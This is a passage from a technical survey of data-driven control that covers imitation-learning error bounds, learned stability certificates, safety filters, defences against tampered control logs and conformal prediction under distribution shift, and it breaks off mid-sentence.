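If every demonstration starts with y = 0, then y stays at zero and the log contains u₁ = −z and u₂ = 0.5z, whatever the value of a. A linear imitator that matches the expert perfectly on this log must have the form u₁ = py − z and u₂ = qy + 0.5z, and its closed loop obeys y⁺ = (a + p)y. Stability requires p to be between −2.2 and −0.2 if a is 1.2, and between 0.2 and 2.2 if a is −1.2, so no value of p stabilizes both systems. With p = 0, a deviation of 0.001 in y grows by 20% per step and reaches 1 after 38 steps.

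The copied term −z causes the instability. Without control, z keeps y from growing, but −z cancels this effect. The expert compensates with the term −ay, but this term has no effect in the demonstrations because y is always zero there. Applying no input would keep both systems stable but would not imitate the expert.

In this linear example, an imitator that starts exactly at y = 0 never goes wrong. The full proof adds a nonlinear first step in which the expert cancels an unknown function. The learner can only estimate that function from the demonstrations, and the estimation error pushes the state off the recorded line.

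In their slides on the result, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, state the bound for n demonstrations and a task of H steps. For any whole number k, there is a family of problems for which some algorithm has an error of at most n^(−k) on the expert's own states. Yet for any algorithm that returns a simple controller, some problem in the family makes the extra cost of running it at least

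constant · min(1, 2^H · n^(−k)).

With 1,000 demonstrations and k = 2, the error on the expert's states is one in a million, but 2^H passes a million at 20 steps. Doubling the number of demonstrations postpones the failure by only two steps.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees only the expert's trajectories and does not know f. It also assumes that the imitator's action is a smooth function of the current state, plus at most random noise that is independent of the state. Under these assumptions, it covers every training algorithm, including reinforcement learning from a fixed log. It is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that a typical robot behaves this way. It also does not apply to discrete choices such as chess moves, where an imitator can match the expert exactly most of the time and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to H.

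### Ways around the theorem

Controllers outside the theorem's conditions can avoid the bound. In the example above, alternating between p = 1.2 and p = −1.2 brings y to zero within two steps, whichever system is real. Choosing between the two values at random also works with high probability. After ten steps, y has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being nonzero, in which case it has grown more than 6,000-fold. Simchowitz and colleagues see this as a possible reason for the success of diffusion policies, which are networks that generate actions by random sampling and can represent several distinct options. In their simulation of a hard but stable system, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary imitation, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. In the long run, however, applying no input did better than every learned controller.

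Robotics engineers use the term *action chunking* for executing several actions without looking at the state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking prevents exponential growth if the system is stable without control and the chunks are long enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. If the imitator in the example commits to four actions at a time, computed as if y were zero, the system's own stability shrinks y to 16% of its initial size over those four steps, for either value of a. Predicting four actions but executing only the first before predicting again does not help, because the imitator then reacts at every step as before. The drawback of chunking is that the controller cannot respond to a gust until the chunk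 ends.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, no algorithm or type of controller can avoid exponential error from the expert's trajectories alone, so different data is needed. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during execution and record the actions the expert intended. In the example, a little noise in u₁ makes y nonzero, and the expert's next action reveals a. The noise does not have to be persistently exciting, because the imitator's errors enter through the same inputs as the noise and push the state in the same directions. Some demonstrations should stay free of noise, since noise shifts the average trajectory of a nonlinear system. In simulations of a running "cheetah" and a humanoid, this approach matched or beat methods that repeatedly ask the expert to correct the learner.

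These results indicate which training methods are likely to work, but they do not certify a controller. They bound the imitator's error by a constant times its error on the demonstrations, and the constant depends on C, ρ and the smoothness of the unknown system.

### The network as part of the unknown system

After training, the network and the system it controls form a closed loop that an engineer can test as a black box. Trajectory sampling works as before as long as nobody retrains the network, and the number of runs it needs does not depend on the number of weights.

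A guarantee for every state is much harder to obtain this way, because it needs a Lipschitz constant for the closed loop. If the next state changes by at most L₁ per unit of state and L₂ per unit of input, and the network's output changes by at most L₃ per unit of state, the closed-loop constant is at most L₁ + L₂L₃. A quick upper bound on L₃ is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. Four layers with a maximum factor of 3 each give a bound of 81, although the true value of L₃ may be far smaller. If the closed-loop constant is ten times as large, the grid must be ten times as fine along every axis, which for six state variables means a million times as many points.

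Sensors make the problem worse because the readings that the network uses become part of the state. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) therefore train a second network, the *encoder*, to compress each state into a point in a two-dimensional *latent space*. They carry out the proof in that space.

Compression discards information, so one latent point can have many possible successors. For example, let x⁺ = x + y and y⁺ = 0.1x − y, and let the encoder keep only z = x + y. Then z⁺ = 1.1x. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1 and z is 1, x could be anything from 0 to 1, so z⁺ could be anything from 0 to 1.1. Reed and colleagues model this range with a Gaussian process that has an extra coordinate for the lost information. They let the coordinate take all its values to get a range of next points, then widen that range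 by an error bound.

They then divide the latent space into cells and list the cells that each one could lead to. To place the unsafe regions and the goal in this space, they encode 500,000 random samples and add a margin for states the samples missed, which makes the unsafe regions slightly too large and the goal slightly too small. A standard search finds the cells from which every path reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe regions. By the theorem, every original state in such a cell also reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe regions, with a confidence that was at least 99.99% in the experiments.

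That confidence covers the sampling of the regions but not the other assumptions. The method needs independent, noise-free transitions and a known set that contains every possible next state. Its error bound also uses the kernel norm, which engineers have trouble supplying in safe Bayesian optimisation. Reed and colleagues propose deriving the norm from a Lipschitz constant, but that constant again needs justification.

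The largest test of this latent-space method has 26 dimensions. In it, a network trained by reinforcement learning steers a simulated robot around obstacles to a goal, using 24 laser range readings and the direction to the goal. The method verified 48% of the latent space on average. Building the table of cells took about 6,200 seconds, and training the encoder took about 500. On a six-dimensional system, the method verified the whole latent space, while a direct attempt in the original space ran for 3,064 seconds and verified only states already in the goal.

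The method had less to compress than the figure of 26 suggests. In a room with fixed obstacles, the robot's position determines all 24 laser readings, so two numbers carry nearly all the information. A machine with 26 independent state variables would be a much harder test. The theory also assumes continuous dynamics, but the robot's laser readings jump when a beam passes the edge of an obstacle. Reed and colleagues acknowledge the jumps and argue that their model covers them with a wider, continuous range of outcomes. Their argument is plausible, but relying on it makes the proof for the robot less secure than the proofs for the smooth examples.

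### Training a controller together with its proof

An engineer who knows which functions appear in the equations of motion can train a controller and its stability proof together. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) write the system as ẋ = A·Z(x, u), where Z lists the known functions, and compute A from the log. They train one network as the controller and another as a Lyapunov function V. The loss is zero if, at every sampled state, V is at least ε|x|² and falls at a rate of at least ε|x|². They subtract each network's value at the origin from its output, so both are exactly zero at the equilibrium. Training starts from a V close to a multiple of |x|². If the machine limits the input, a final tanh layer keeps the controller within that limit.

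Between rounds of training, search programs look for states that violate the conditions and add them to the samples. When they find none, a solver called dReal checks the rest of the region. It divides the region into boxes and computes bounds on V and its rate of change that hold throughout each box. A box passes if its bounds satisfy the conditions, and otherwise the solver splits it. If a box becomes very small without passing, the solver reports a possible violation and training resumes. The same cycle of training and checking produced the neural barrier certificates for fixed closed loops, but here training also changes the controller.

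The solver cannot finish near the equilibrium because V and its rate of change both approach zero there and the computed bounds always include zero. Hu and colleagues therefore cut out a small ball around the equilibrium and use a linear approximation of the closed loop to prove convergence inside it. This proof holds up to a radius inversely proportional to a bound on the closed loop's curvature, so the ball must be smaller than that radius. The table gives both radii for their three simulated systems, in coordinates scaled so that the region runs from −1 to 1.

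| System | States | Functions in the list | Samples | Noise | Radius of the ball | Limit of the local proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 6 | 300 | none | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Magnetic levitation | 3 | 6 | 50 | none | 0.04 | 0.062 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 4 | 50 | up to 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

In all three cases, the solver confirmed the conditions outside the ball. This proves convergence from every starting state in a level set of V that fits inside the region. For the Lorenz system, the region extends only one unit from the origin, while the uncontrolled chaotic motion ranges over tens of units.

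The weakest step in the proof is the bound on curvature, which Hu and colleagues compute as the largest value at densely sampled points in the ball. The true maximum could be higher. According to the table, the local proof for the Lorenz system holds unless the samples underestimated the curvature by a factor of about eight, but a factor of 1.6 would be enough to invalidate the proof for magnetic levitation. The identified model and the network are fully known, unlike the true dynamics, so an engineer could fix this by bounding the curvature with interval arithmetic as well.

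With noisy data, V must decrease for every system consistent with the data. Hu and colleagues assume a bound on the noise energy and add two terms to the decrease condition, weighted by a number that they train along with the networks. The bound they assume grows in proportion to the number of samples, so more data can make the proof harder. They still certified the pendulum with 1,000 samples.

A three-state system is small, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the dimension, as the number of samples in a grid does. Hu and colleagues leave the problem of handling this growth in larger systems to future work.

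### A certified filter around an uncertified network

A network that reads hundreds of sensor values is far too large for such a solver to verify. An engineer can leave it unverified and check each of its actions before the machine carries it out, as a safety filter does for adaptive cruise control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) builds such a filter without a model of the robot. The filter uses a noisy log to compute zonotopes that contain every state the robot could reach at each step of a plan.

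At each step, the network proposes an action. The filter searches for a plan whose reachable sets all avoid the obstacles and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The robot executes the first action of that plan, or brakes if the filter finds no such plan. The network also loses reward for unsafe proposals, so it can learn to need fewer corrections. The filter works from the first step of training, when the network's weights are still random.

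The filter has to check a whole plan because a robot needs time to stop. In the cruise-control example, the car was still keeping the required distance but could no longer brake hard enough to maintain it.

Selim and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe at all times. They assume linear dynamics, known bounds on the disturbances and sensor errors, obstacles that do not move, and a braking manoeuvre that is always available. The proof relies heavily on the last assumption, because the published optimisation requires plans to last longer than the robot needs to stop, but not to end at a standstill. A plan that swerves around a post can satisfy every constraint even though braking in a straight line would hit the post. A stricter version would accept only plans that end in a safe stop and would keep the previous plan as a fallback.

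The simulated tests of the filter used a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot, and a quadrotor whose network takes 189 inputs, 180 of them laser readings. The table compares the filter with the same learning algorithm without a filter and with two earlier safety methods, SECAS and SAILR.

| Method | Turtlebot reached goal | Turtlebot collided | Quadrotor reached goal | Quadrotor collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
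| No filter | 38% | 17% | 46% | 22% |
| Selim and colleagues' filter | 55% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| SECAS | 53% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| SAILR | 50% | 4.9% | 60% | 5.6% |

The absence of collisions is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not guarantee it, at least for the Turtlebot. That robot drives forward and turns, so its change in position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, which no single linear system can describe. SECAS also had no collisions, using a cruder approximation of the dynamics.

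The network's size does not affect the filter's proof, because the proof depends only on the robot's physical state and the action it executes after filtering. The proof covers safety but does not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, so a robot that brakes and stays still counts as safe. Even with the filter, 45% of the Turtlebot's attempts and 32% of the quadrotor's ended without reaching the goal.

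## What if someone has tampered with the data?

Every certificate so far assumes that the log accurately records what the system did. If someone has changed the numbers, the engineer may have a correct proof about a different system.

Changing one number in the log can lead an engineer to certify an unstable controller. In the scalar example x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the inputs 0 and −1 took the state from 1 to 1.2 and then to 0.44. If someone changes the recorded 1.2 to −1.2, the log fits x⁺ = −1.2x + u exactly, because (−1.2)·(−1.2) − 1 is also 0.44. The altered log also meets the rank condition, so no other linear system fits it. The engineer can then prove that any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises the system in the altered log. On the real system, those gains give a closed-loop coefficient between 1.4 and 3.4, so the state grows by more than 40% at every step.

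Researchers call this kind of tampering *data poisoning*. In the studies of control data below, the adversary alters the log during the experiment or in storage, before the engineer designs the controller, and does not interfere once the controller is running. All the damage comes from the controller, which the engineer designs without knowing that the data was altered.

### How much damage a false log can do

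*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the scalar example generalises to every controllable linear system with fully measured states and a persistently exciting input. For each such system, there is a false log that is a valid trajectory of a different controllable system, and every linear gain that stabilises this false system destabilises the real one. The adversary changes only the recorded states and does not need to know A, B or the engineer's design method. Richer inputs do not prevent the attack, because they only ensure that the false log uniquely determines the false system.

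The adversary can be sure the attack will work only if the apparent system differs enough from the real one. When b = 1, the stabilising gains for x⁺ = ax + bu form an interval of width 2. If the false a is less than 2 away from the true one, the two intervals overlap, so a gain chosen to stabilise the apparent system may or may not stabilise the real one. Digge and colleagues prove a similar threshold for the type of change they study in larger systems.

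Digge and colleagues tested the result in simulation on the batch reactor that De Persis and Tesi had used, with a log of 15 samples. The solver found a gain and confirmed that the apparent closed loop was stable, but with that gain every eigenvalue of the real closed loop had a magnitude above 1, so the state diverged. Adding noise of up to 0.05 to the data did not change this. The team considers the tampering stealthy because the solver gives no warning, but the false states soon became much larger than the real ones, so an engineer who knows what readings are plausible for the reactor might well notice.

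Smaller changes can also do damage if the adversary knows the design method. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, studied virtual reference feedback tuning, which chooses a controller's parameters by least squares so that the closed loop imitates a reference model. Their test system was a simulated flexible transmission, a standard benchmark, with a log of 512 samples covering about 26 seconds. They limited the changes to a percentage of the size of each recorded signal and counted how many of 512 designs were unstable. These are the results for random inputs:

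| Change to recorded inputs | Outputs changed by 1% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5% | 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 34.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 1.75% | 54.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

Random noise 20% as large as the input had little effect on performance, so the damage came from how the adversary chose the changes, not just from their size.

Almost no design became unstable when the recorded inputs were intact, and Russo and Proutiere suggest strict integrity checks on those inputs. But intact inputs do not protect every design method. In preliminary tests on the batch reactor with De Persis and Tesi's formulas, Russo and Proutiere could destabilise the closed loop by altering only the outputs, with changes limited to 0.001. Those formulas assume noise-free data, so they leave no margin for error. A longer log did not help either. When the adversary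 altered the inputs, smaller changes were enough to destabilise the loop with 50 samples than with 15.

### What a log cannot reveal about itself

An engineer may be able to protect part of the log, for example with encryption, but protecting all of it is often too expensive. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) study what the engineer can still guarantee when only part of the log is protected. They assume that the recorded inputs and some sensors' records are protected, and that the engineer knows which records these are. The adversary knows the system and all the data, and can rewrite the other sensors' stored records in any way. They also assume that the system is linear and noise-free, and that all sensors measure accurately while the controller runs. Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge that such an all-knowing adversary is unrealistic,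 but use it to analyse the worst case.

A machine that compresses a spring of unknown stiffness illustrates their three results. The log records the spring's displacement and the force, but only the displacement record is protected. In the log, the force in newtons is always 50 times the displacement in metres. The stiffness may be 50 newtons per metre and the log intact, or the stiffness may be 150 and someone has divided every force reading by three.

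Both histories leave identical files, so no detector that uses only the log can distinguish them. Shinohara and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever at least one record is unprotected, even if the engineer knows that the adversary altered only a few records. Extra sensors help only if the engineer knows how their readings are related. For example, if three force sensors are known to be identical, a majority vote would expose one false record. That knowledge comes from a model of the sensors, which an engineer with only the data does not have.

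The force record also doesn't help with worst-case design. Tampering could explain any mismatch, so every stiffness remains possible and the set of consistent systems is the same as if the record were blank. No controller designed from the full log can therefore have a better worst-case guarantee than the best one designed from the protected part. An engineer who considers tampering unlikely might still get better average performance by using the full log, but without a guarantee against this adversary.

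Finally, suppose the force must never exceed 20 newtons. At a displacement of 0.2 metres, the force is 10 newtons if the stiffness is 50 and 30 newtons if it is 150. The stiffness could be higher still, so the log cannot certify the limit at any displacement except zero. The general result applies when the protected outputs are enough to determine the state and at least one of them is not zero when the controller takes over. It means only that the stored data cannot rule out the real machine exceeding the limit. Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the record of every output that has a hard safety limit.

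Knowledge from outside the log can overcome these limits. A data sheet that gives the spring's stiffness as 150 would expose the false record. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) recommends combining such knowledge with statistical tests that do not depend on it, because the engineer's beliefs about the system may be biased.

### Rebuilding the log from live measurements

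Accurate live measurements can also supply the missing knowledge. If the displacement is 0.1 metres and the live force reading is 15 newtons, the stiffness is 150 newtons per metre. Multiplying the protected displacements by 150 recovers the true force record, and comparing it with the stored one reveals the tampering. This is consistent with the limit on detection, which applies only to the stored log.

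Shinohara and colleagues use this idea in *Secure DeePC*, a version of the predictive controller that plans with weighted sums of recorded windows. It works in three steps:

1. The controller starts with the protected records alone. It enforces the limits on the inputs and the protected outputs, and adds a small random signal to its inputs.
2. It waits until the live inputs are persistently exciting of order 2p, where p is the number of past steps in each window. It then computes a linear rule that gives the unprotected outputs from the last p inputs and protected outputs.
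3. It applies this rule to the stored protected records to rebuild the others, except for the first p samples. From then on, it runs ordinary DeePC with all the limits in force.

The linear rule exists because the protected outputs over p steps, together with the inputs, determine the state, and the state determines every other output. If there are m inputs, the random signal provides enough excitation within 2(m + 1)p − 1 steps with probability one.

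After the switch, the controller matches predictive control with the true model and satisfies all the limits. This guarantee requires the system to be controllable, the protected outputs to determine the state, and p to be at least the number of states. The stored inputs must also be exciting enough for ordinary DeePC, and a permitted plan must exist at the switch and at every later step. This last condition is the hardest to ensure because the controller ignores the limits on unprotected outputs while it is learning. By the time of the switch, it may have brought the system to a state from which no plan can satisfy those limits.

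The test simulated a linear model of an inverted pendulum on a cart. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but the record of the cart's speed was unprotected and false. The speed had to stay within 1 metre per second in either direction, and the stored log had 120 samples taken a tenth of a second apart. In 20 trials from random starting positions, ordinary DeePC with the full log diverged every time. A controller that used only the protected records followed its targets well but broke the speed limit. Secure DeePC broke it slightly at the start and then satisfied every limit.

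With p = 10 and one input, the learning phase takes at most 39 steps, or 3.9 seconds. An engineer could instead discard the stored log and collect a new one, but ordinary DeePC would then need at least 67 samples in this test. The protected records also keep the unstable pendulum upright during the learning phase, but nothing enforces the speed limit during that time. If exceeding a limit even briefly could destroy the machine, the engineer needs to protect the record of the limited quantity from the beginning.

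The method also assumes no noise. In the test, the added random signal was at most 0.0001 newtons, while the input limit was 5 newtons. Ordinary sensor noise could hide the effect of such a small signal, and a larger signal would disturb the machine more. Shinohara and colleagues note that noise generally prevents exact recovery of the linear rule, and they leave noisy data and false live measurements to future work.

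### When a limit on the tampering helps

An engineer might treat tampering as one more disturbance and rely on a noise bound. Russo proves that this works, meaning that the true system remains among those consistent with the data, if and only if the actual noise plus the effect of the tampering stays within the assumed bound.

In the scalar log with the changed sign, the true system would need disturbances of −2.4 and 2.88 to produce the recorded states. A noise bound of 0.1 therefore excludes the true system, even though the log fits another linear system perfectly. A bound of 2.88 includes the true system, but also so many others that no single gain stabilises them all. Wind does not depend on the bound used in the proof, but an adversary who knows the bound can exceed it.

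The theory for bounded noise applies if something outside the adversary's control limits how much the data can be changed. For example, the engineer might reject any reading that differs by more than a set amount from that of a trusted but less accurate sensor. Kaminaga and Sasahara give a test that covers errors in the recorded inputs, states and next states together, if these errors satisfy a known quadratic bound. For the standard cases of disturbances and measurement noise, the test finds a controller whenever a single gain and Lyapunov function work for all systems consistent with the data. The proof covers the worst case within the bound, so it holds whether the errors are accidental or malicious.

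Other methods limit how many records the adversary can alter instead of how much each one can change. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, estimate the matrix A of a stable system without inputs from a single run. The adversary can replace the states at s of the T time steps with any values, but must choose those steps without looking at the data. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the error in A is at most

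√(k/T) + √(ns/T),

where n is the number of states and k is the number of nonzero entries in A. For four states, 16 nonzero entries and 10,000 steps, the first term is 0.04. If 1% of the steps are false, the second term is 0.2, and a longer run does not reduce it unless the share of false steps falls.

When the data come from many separate runs, an analysis can let the adversary choose which runs to corrupt after seeing the data. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) shows that corrupting a share η of the runs, for η below one half, adds an error of order √η, so halving this error requires cutting η to a quarter of its value. Neither result helps in the spring example, where the adversary could alter every force reading.

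Learned controllers also need trustworthy data. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a network to imitate recorded behaviour when some trajectories may be false. It uses a small verified set to identify suspicious trajectories and gives them less weight in training. The engineer needs some trajectories that the adversary could not reach, but does not need to know how the adversary altered the data.

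## What if the environment changes after certification?

Three kinds of change between certifying a closed loop and operating it can void the certificate, even if the proof has no errors.

The dynamics can change after certification, and the change can make a stable system unstable. In the scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the gain K = −2 gives the stable closed loop x⁺ = −0.8x. If a replacement motor responds 20% more strongly to the same command, the system becomes x⁺ = 1.2x + 1.2u. The same gain now gives x⁺ = −1.2x, and the state's magnitude grows by 20% per step.

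The conditions can also change while the machine stays the same, which is called *distribution shift*. Suppose a car's controller fails in half of all drives on ice and never on other roads. If 1% of the recorded drives were on ice, the overall failure rate is 0.5%, so an engineer would be right to certify a rate below 1%. In a cold month when 40% of drives are on ice, the same controller fails in 20% of all drives.

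Finally, a new controller can change the behaviour that the engineer measured under the old one. Suppose a pedestrian strays at most half a metre from the predicted path when a car passes three metres away, so the engineer plans a new route with a half-metre margin. The new route takes the car much closer, and the pedestrian jumps a full metre aside, which exceeds the margin.

### How much shift to allow for

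Conformal prediction, which turns K calibration scores into a limit C on the score of a new run, fails under all three changes because the new score is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Lindemann and colleagues describe *robust conformal prediction*, which widens C to allow for a shift of limited size. It assumes that the distributions of the old and new scores differ by at most ρ in an *f-divergence*, one of a family of distance measures that each use a convex function f. If a limit covers a share β of the old scores, the smallest share of the new scores it can cover is

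g(β) = the smallest z in [0, 1] with β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

To cover a new run with probability 1 − ε, the engineer finds the largest β for which g(β) is at most 1 − ε. For the two distances below, the engineer then computes C as before, but with β in place of 1 − ε.

The formula is simplest for the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For this distance, g(β) = β − ρ, so the engineer needs β = 1 − ε + ρ. With 99 calibration runs and ε = 5%, C is the 95th smallest score without a shift and the 98th for ρ = 3%. For ρ = 5%, C is infinite, and more calibration data would not help, because the shift could give 5% of new runs enormous scores. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice, is finite only if the old conditions could also have produced the new scores. A divergence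 of 0.05 raises β to about 99.2%, so a finite C requires about 120 runs, compared with 19 without a shift.

The engineer still has to supply ρ, which depends on conditions nobody has sampled yet. Sampling them would remove the need for ρ. About 1,700 runs under the new conditions would bound the probability of a single event to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. But 59 of those runs are enough to calibrate a new limit from scratch with the same confidence. Supplying ρ is therefore useful mainly when its value comes from other knowledge, such as weather records that limit how often the roads freeze.

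An engineer who knows exactly how the mix of conditions will change can use *weighted conformal prediction*. This method assumes that the car behaves as before under each condition, and weights each calibration run by its condition's new frequency divided by its old one. In the example with ice, each icy drive gets a weight of 0.40/0.01 = 40 and every other drive a weight of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. Reweighting still requires enough data from the conditions that become more common. If only one of 99 calibration drives was on ice, a new icy drive has 29% of the total weight. The method treats the new drive's unknown score as infinite, so the limit is infinite too. A finite limit for icy days would take about 760 calibration drives, about eight of them on ice.

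*Adaptive conformal prediction* makes no assumption about the shift. It adjusts the miss rate used to compute C after every prediction:

ε_next = ε_now + γ · (ε − e),

where e is 1 if the last score exceeded its limit and 0 otherwise. With ε = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.95 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, so one miss balances 19 hits. Over a long enough time, the share of misses approaches 5% however the environment changes. The guarantee covers only this long-run average, and the method reacts only after a miss. Starting from 5%, it can miss six times in a row before the rate falls below zero and the limit becomes infinite. If a miss can mean a collision, one may already be too many.

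### When the environment reacts to the controller

The pedestrian example is circular, because the car's plan depends on the margin and the margin depends on how the pedestrian reacts to the plan. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, get around this by changing the plan in limited steps. They start with a margin r₀ large enough to be safe and repeat the following in episodes:

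1. Plan a route that stays clear of the pedestrian's predicted path by the required distance plus r.
2. Drive it many times and compute q, a high quantile of the largest prediction errors.
3. Choose the next margin r′ so that r′ ≥ q + β · ‖π′ − π‖, where π and π′ are the old and new plans.

The constant β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the plan. It comes from Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian. The new plan π′ itself depends on r′, so they also assume that the plan changes by at most L per unit of margin. With κ = βL, the requirement becomes r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|, and if κ is below 1 the smallest solution is

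r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

For example, if the margin is 2 metres, the measured errors stay below 0.8 metres and κ is 0.25, the next margin is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. The 0.24 metres added to the 0.8-metre error bound covers the pedestrian's possible reaction to the new plan.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the pedestrian stays within the margin in 90% of runs, and drove each plan 1,000 times. The margin settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target. When they instead set each new margin to q without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes. In a second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others, and there were no collisions under any of the rules they compared. The other five had learned to avoid collisions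 and barely reacted to the change of plan, so this test provides little evidence about the allowance.

The proof that the margin converges requires κ to be below one third, but the quadcopter test used 0.6, so the theorem doesn't explain why the margin settled there. A worst-case β grows quickly with the length of the plan. In the pedestrian model, a small displacement at a distance of 0.8 from the car can grow by about 7.6% per step, or 39-fold over the 50 steps of a run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow β to be estimated from data instead, but samples give only a lower limit on a Lipschitz constant. Each episode has its own 5% risk of misleading calibration data. Splitting a total risk of 5% across 20 episodes, as is done for repeated tests, would raise the quantile used for q only from 93.9% to 95.5%.

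A new controller can cause the same problem without any pedestrian, by taking the machine to states where the old data do not apply. Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2024), in *Data-conforming data-driven control*, give an example with the true dynamics

x₁⁺ = 0.98x₁ + 0.1x₂ + x₂²/9 + w₁

x₂⁺ = 0.95x₂ + 0.1u + w₂.

The original controller keeps x₂ close to zero, so the quadratic term hardly affects the 500 recorded steps and a linear model fits them well. The controller that is optimal for this model lets x₂ vary more. The quadratic term then pushes x₁ up, and the controller responds by driving x₂ further from zero, which makes the term larger. Only 23.4% of 1,000 simulated runs with the new controller remained stable.

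Their remedy is to add a penalty to the design problem,

γ · ‖Σ − Σ_data‖²,

where Σ is the covariance of the state that the linear model predicts under the new controller, and Σ_data is the covariance in the log. The problem remains convex and easy to solve. With γ at 20, 100 and 1,000, the share of stable runs rose to 83.7%, 93.2% and 98.5%. In a variant where the effect of the input depends on the state, this penalty reached only about 45%, but a version that also compares the inputs with the recorded ones reached 99.7%. The resulting gains, (−0.19, −8.5), were close to the original controller's (−0.2, −9.0), so much of the safety came from changing the controller very little.

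This method reduces the risk of leaving the region covered by the data, but it does not prove safety, because it predicts Σ with the same linear model whose validity is in doubt, and a covariance does not limit rare excursions. It is best suited to small steps, with new data collected after each one.

### Adapting while staying safe

If the dynamics have changed in a known form, a controller can adjust to them during operation. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, considers systems of the form

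ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + G(x)u,

where f, F and G are known and θ is a list of unknown constants with a known bound, ‖θ‖ ≤ θ_max. The safe set is where a barrier function h is positive. The controller keeps an estimate θ̂ and updates it so as to control the growth of an energy function,

E = −ln(h/(1 + h)) + cV + ½(θ̂ − θ)ᵀΓ⁻¹(θ̂ − θ).

V is a Lyapunov function, and the engineer chooses the weights c and Γ. The logarithm makes E infinite at the edge of the safe set, so the system stays safe as long as E is finite.

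A one-dimensional case shows how this works without knowing θ. Let x be a drone's distance from a wall, θ an unknown steady wind and u the speed that the controller adds, so that ẋ = θ + u and h = x. Leave out V, and let the controller enforce the barrier condition for the estimated wind, u + θ̂ ≥ −x. The estimate follows the rule

dθ̂/dt = −g/(x(1 + x)),

where g is the adaptation gain, the one-dimensional version of Γ. Near the wall, the estimate rapidly becomes more pessimistic, whatever the wind is doing. In the rate of change of E, the unknown θ cancels:

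dE/dt = −(u + θ̂)/(x(1 + x)) ≤ 1/(1 + x) ≤ 1.

E therefore rises by at most 1 per second and cannot become infinite in a finite time, so the drone never reaches the wall.

This argument does not require θ̂ to approach θ, so the inputs do not have to be persistently exciting. In Kamaldar's cruise-control simulation, the car drives at a nearly constant speed and the estimate of its drag never converges, but the car stays safe. The full method also uses the measured rate of change of the state to improve the estimate, and the safety proof tolerates any bounded error in that measurement.

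The guaranteed distance can be very small, though. Suppose the drone starts 1 metre from the wall with g = 1, a wind of 1 metre per second towards the wall and an initial estimate of zero. E starts at 1.19 and may reach 11.19 after ten seconds, when the proof guarantees only 0.014 millimetres between the drone and the wall. Kamaldar proves that a fixed margin exists under further conditions, mainly that V pulls the system back strongly enough.

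The bound θ_max must also hold in the real environment. The method keeps the estimate within this bound, so if the engineer sets θ_max to 0.5 in this example, θ̂ stops at −0.5. The controller may then apply as little as u = 0.5 − x, and the real wind blows the drone into the wall. The published optimisation also places no limit on u, whereas a real car's braking force is limited.

Kamaldar proves the result for constant parameters and leaves slowly changing ones to future work. In the drone example, the argument also works for wind that changes at a limited rate, because the change adds only a finite amount to the growth of E. But the guaranteed distance then shrinks even faster. If the change adds a term that F does not contain, such as an air current that depends on the distance to the wall, the cancellation fails.

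### Watching the certificate during operation

All the methods so far either need a limit on the change or guarantee only a long-run average. A monitor can instead check during operation whether the certificate still fits the system's behavior. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for systems with random disturbances. Its barrier B, a version of Lavaei's, is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state and must not rise on average from any safe state. If all three properties hold, a system that starts at x₀ has a probability of at most B(x₀) of ever leaving the safe set. Someone who learns B from data can build in the first two properties, but the third depends on the dynamics, so it may be false from the start or become false later.

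The monitor works like a gambler who bets that B will rise. It starts each run with evidence M = 1 and multiplies it at every step by

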